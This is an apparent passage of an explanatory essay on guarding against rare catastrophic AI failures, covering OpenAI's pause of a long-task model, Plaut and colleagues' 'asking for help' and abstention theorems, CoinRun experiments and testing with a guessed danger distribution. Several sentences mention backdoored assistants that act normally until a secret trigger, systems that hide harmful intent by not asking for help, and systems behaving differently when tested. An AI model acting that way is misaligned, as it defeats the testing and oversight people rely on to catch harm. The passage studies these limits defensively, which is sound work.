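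A system can do harm even when every decision it makes is low-stakes. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. AI systems could still do enormous damage there if people couldn't understand what each piece was for, because they wouldn't know what to correct.

### A failure that testing missed

OpenAI went through such a cycle in 2026 with a model it had trained for long tasks. During limited internal use, the company observed new kinds of failure that its evaluations had not captured, and paused access. It then used the failures to build new evaluations, improved the model's behavior on long tasks, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and gave users more visibility and control before restoring limited access.

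OpenAI's summary describes these events but doesn't give a failure rate. Calculating one would require the number of failures and the number of tasks the model attempted. Three failures would put the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate at about 7.8 in 10,000 if the model had attempted 10,000 tasks, or 7.8 in a million if it had attempted a million. Either bound would apply to the model before the changes, so the developer would have to start counting again for the new version.

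The episode is good evidence that pre-deployment evaluations can miss failures that real use reveals. It also supports releasing such systems gradually, since a company can pause access for a few internal users more easily than it can withdraw a public product. But a developer can learn from the first failure only if it can recover from that failure.

### Asking for help

When a mistake would cause irreparable harm, a learner has to avoid making it even once. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut et al., 2024) observes that nearly all of learning theory assumes that no single mistake is too harmful. Most algorithms for online learning, in which an agent learns while it acts, try all possible behaviors and keep the ones that work.

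Plaut shows why this fails with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent chooses once between two actions. One gives a reward of 1 at every later step, the other gives 0, and nothing indicates which is which. Any rule that chooses wrongly with probability a will choose wrongly with probability 1 − a if we swap the two outcomes, so in at least one version the probability of error is 50% or more. Experience doesn't help, because the agent gains it only after choosing.

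The agent could do better with a mentor who can show it the right action. Plaut and his collaborators designed an algorithm that mostly follows an ordinary learning method but asks the mentor when the current situation is too unlike any the agent has met. They prove that both the number of questions and the total reward lost relative to the mentor grow more slowly than the running time T. The agent therefore asks less and less often, and its average performance approaches the mentor's. If the number of questions grew like √T, an agent that ran 100 times as long would ask only ten times as many.

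The theorem holds even if some actions have permanent effects and the agent can never start over. An early catastrophe would eliminate nearly all of the agent's later reward, so the chance of one has to approach zero as runs get longer. A catastrophe near the end would eliminate little of the reward covered by the theorem, so the protection there is much weaker. The theorem also compares the agent with the mentor, so the agent may copy a catastrophic mistake if the mentor makes one.

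The most important assumption is "local generalization", which means that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones, less reliably the less similar they are. The algorithm also has to measure similarity perfectly, which Plaut calls unrealistic. For example, an assistant might treat two requests as nearly identical because they differ in one word, even though that word makes one of them dangerous.

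Experiments with the video game CoinRun show how hard it can be to recognize an unfamiliar situation. The agent has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to collect it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. They then let the agent ask for help and compared ways of deciding when it should. Several sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than asking at random at the start of a level. One of the two best methods was to ask with a fixed probability at every step. This worked because agents still playing after a long time had usually missed the coin, and running to the wrong place did no harm in this game.

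If no mentor is available, an agent can sometimes decline to act. Plaut and Liaw proved a theorem about an agent that chooses at each step between its trained policy and a safe fallback that earns nothing. The trained policy can earn extremely negative rewards in unfamiliar situations. At first, the agent uses that policy only near situations it knows from training, and it avoids areas where the results turn out to be bad. In the long run, its average reward approaches that of the best possible choices.

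The theorem's key assumption is that the reward can't fall faster than a fixed rate as situations become less familiar. This limits how bad the worst outcome can be, based on how far the agent has moved from what it knows. A sample of losses can't provide such a limit. The theorem also assumes that situations are independent draws from one distribution. An assistant that behaves normally until it meets a secret signal would break the first assumption, because a tiny change in the request would cause a huge change in the harm.

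Plaut and collaborators also tested whether 12 language models would benefit from being able to decline to act, using 144 simulated tasks with software tools. When the instructions described in detail when to quit, the average safety score rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, and the helpfulness score fell by only 0.03. Another language model assigned the scores. This is a useful improvement in average behavior, but even with no failures on 144 randomly drawn tasks, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate would be about 2%.

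A system that wants to cause harm might not ask for help. Plaut accepts this and intends the method as part of training, rather than as a way to catch such a system afterward. Plaut hopes that an agent uncertain about its own goal will have a reason to ask.

### Using a guess about where the danger lies

A developer can also learn to avoid rare catastrophes if she has a rough idea of which inputs cause them. Suppose she can test candidate systems where their mistakes do no harm, such as in a simulation or in a trial where people review the outputs but nobody acts on them. She draws test inputs from a distribution based on her guess about which ones are dangerous. This distribution can be inaccurate, as long as it gives every input on which a system fails a probability of at least 1/a times that input's true share of the system's failures, for some number a.

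Each test of a system that has any failures then exposes one with probability at least 1/a. The chance that m tests all miss is at most

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{a}\right)^m \le e^{-m/a}$$

If a is 100, about 300 clean tests of one system are enough for 95% confidence. To choose among 1,000 candidates, she needs about 990 tests of each. The probability of failure in ordinary traffic doesn't appear in the formula, so the result would be the same for a failure that affects one request in a trillion.

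If the developer also wants the most useful candidate, she can subtract a penalty for each catastrophe from the candidate's reward for good answers. A low tolerance for risk normally requires an enormous penalty, and a larger penalty requires more tests. With the guess, she can cap the penalty at about *a* times the largest possible reward and still pick a suitable system. This version requires that she know the distribution of ordinary inputs and that at least one candidate never fail.

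The guess has to be good enough for every candidate, including one that fails in a way she has never considered. It also has to account for systems that might behave differently in the test setting or find a way to affect the world outside it. If she assigns zero probability to some failing input, a is infinite, and no number of clean tests supports the guarantee.
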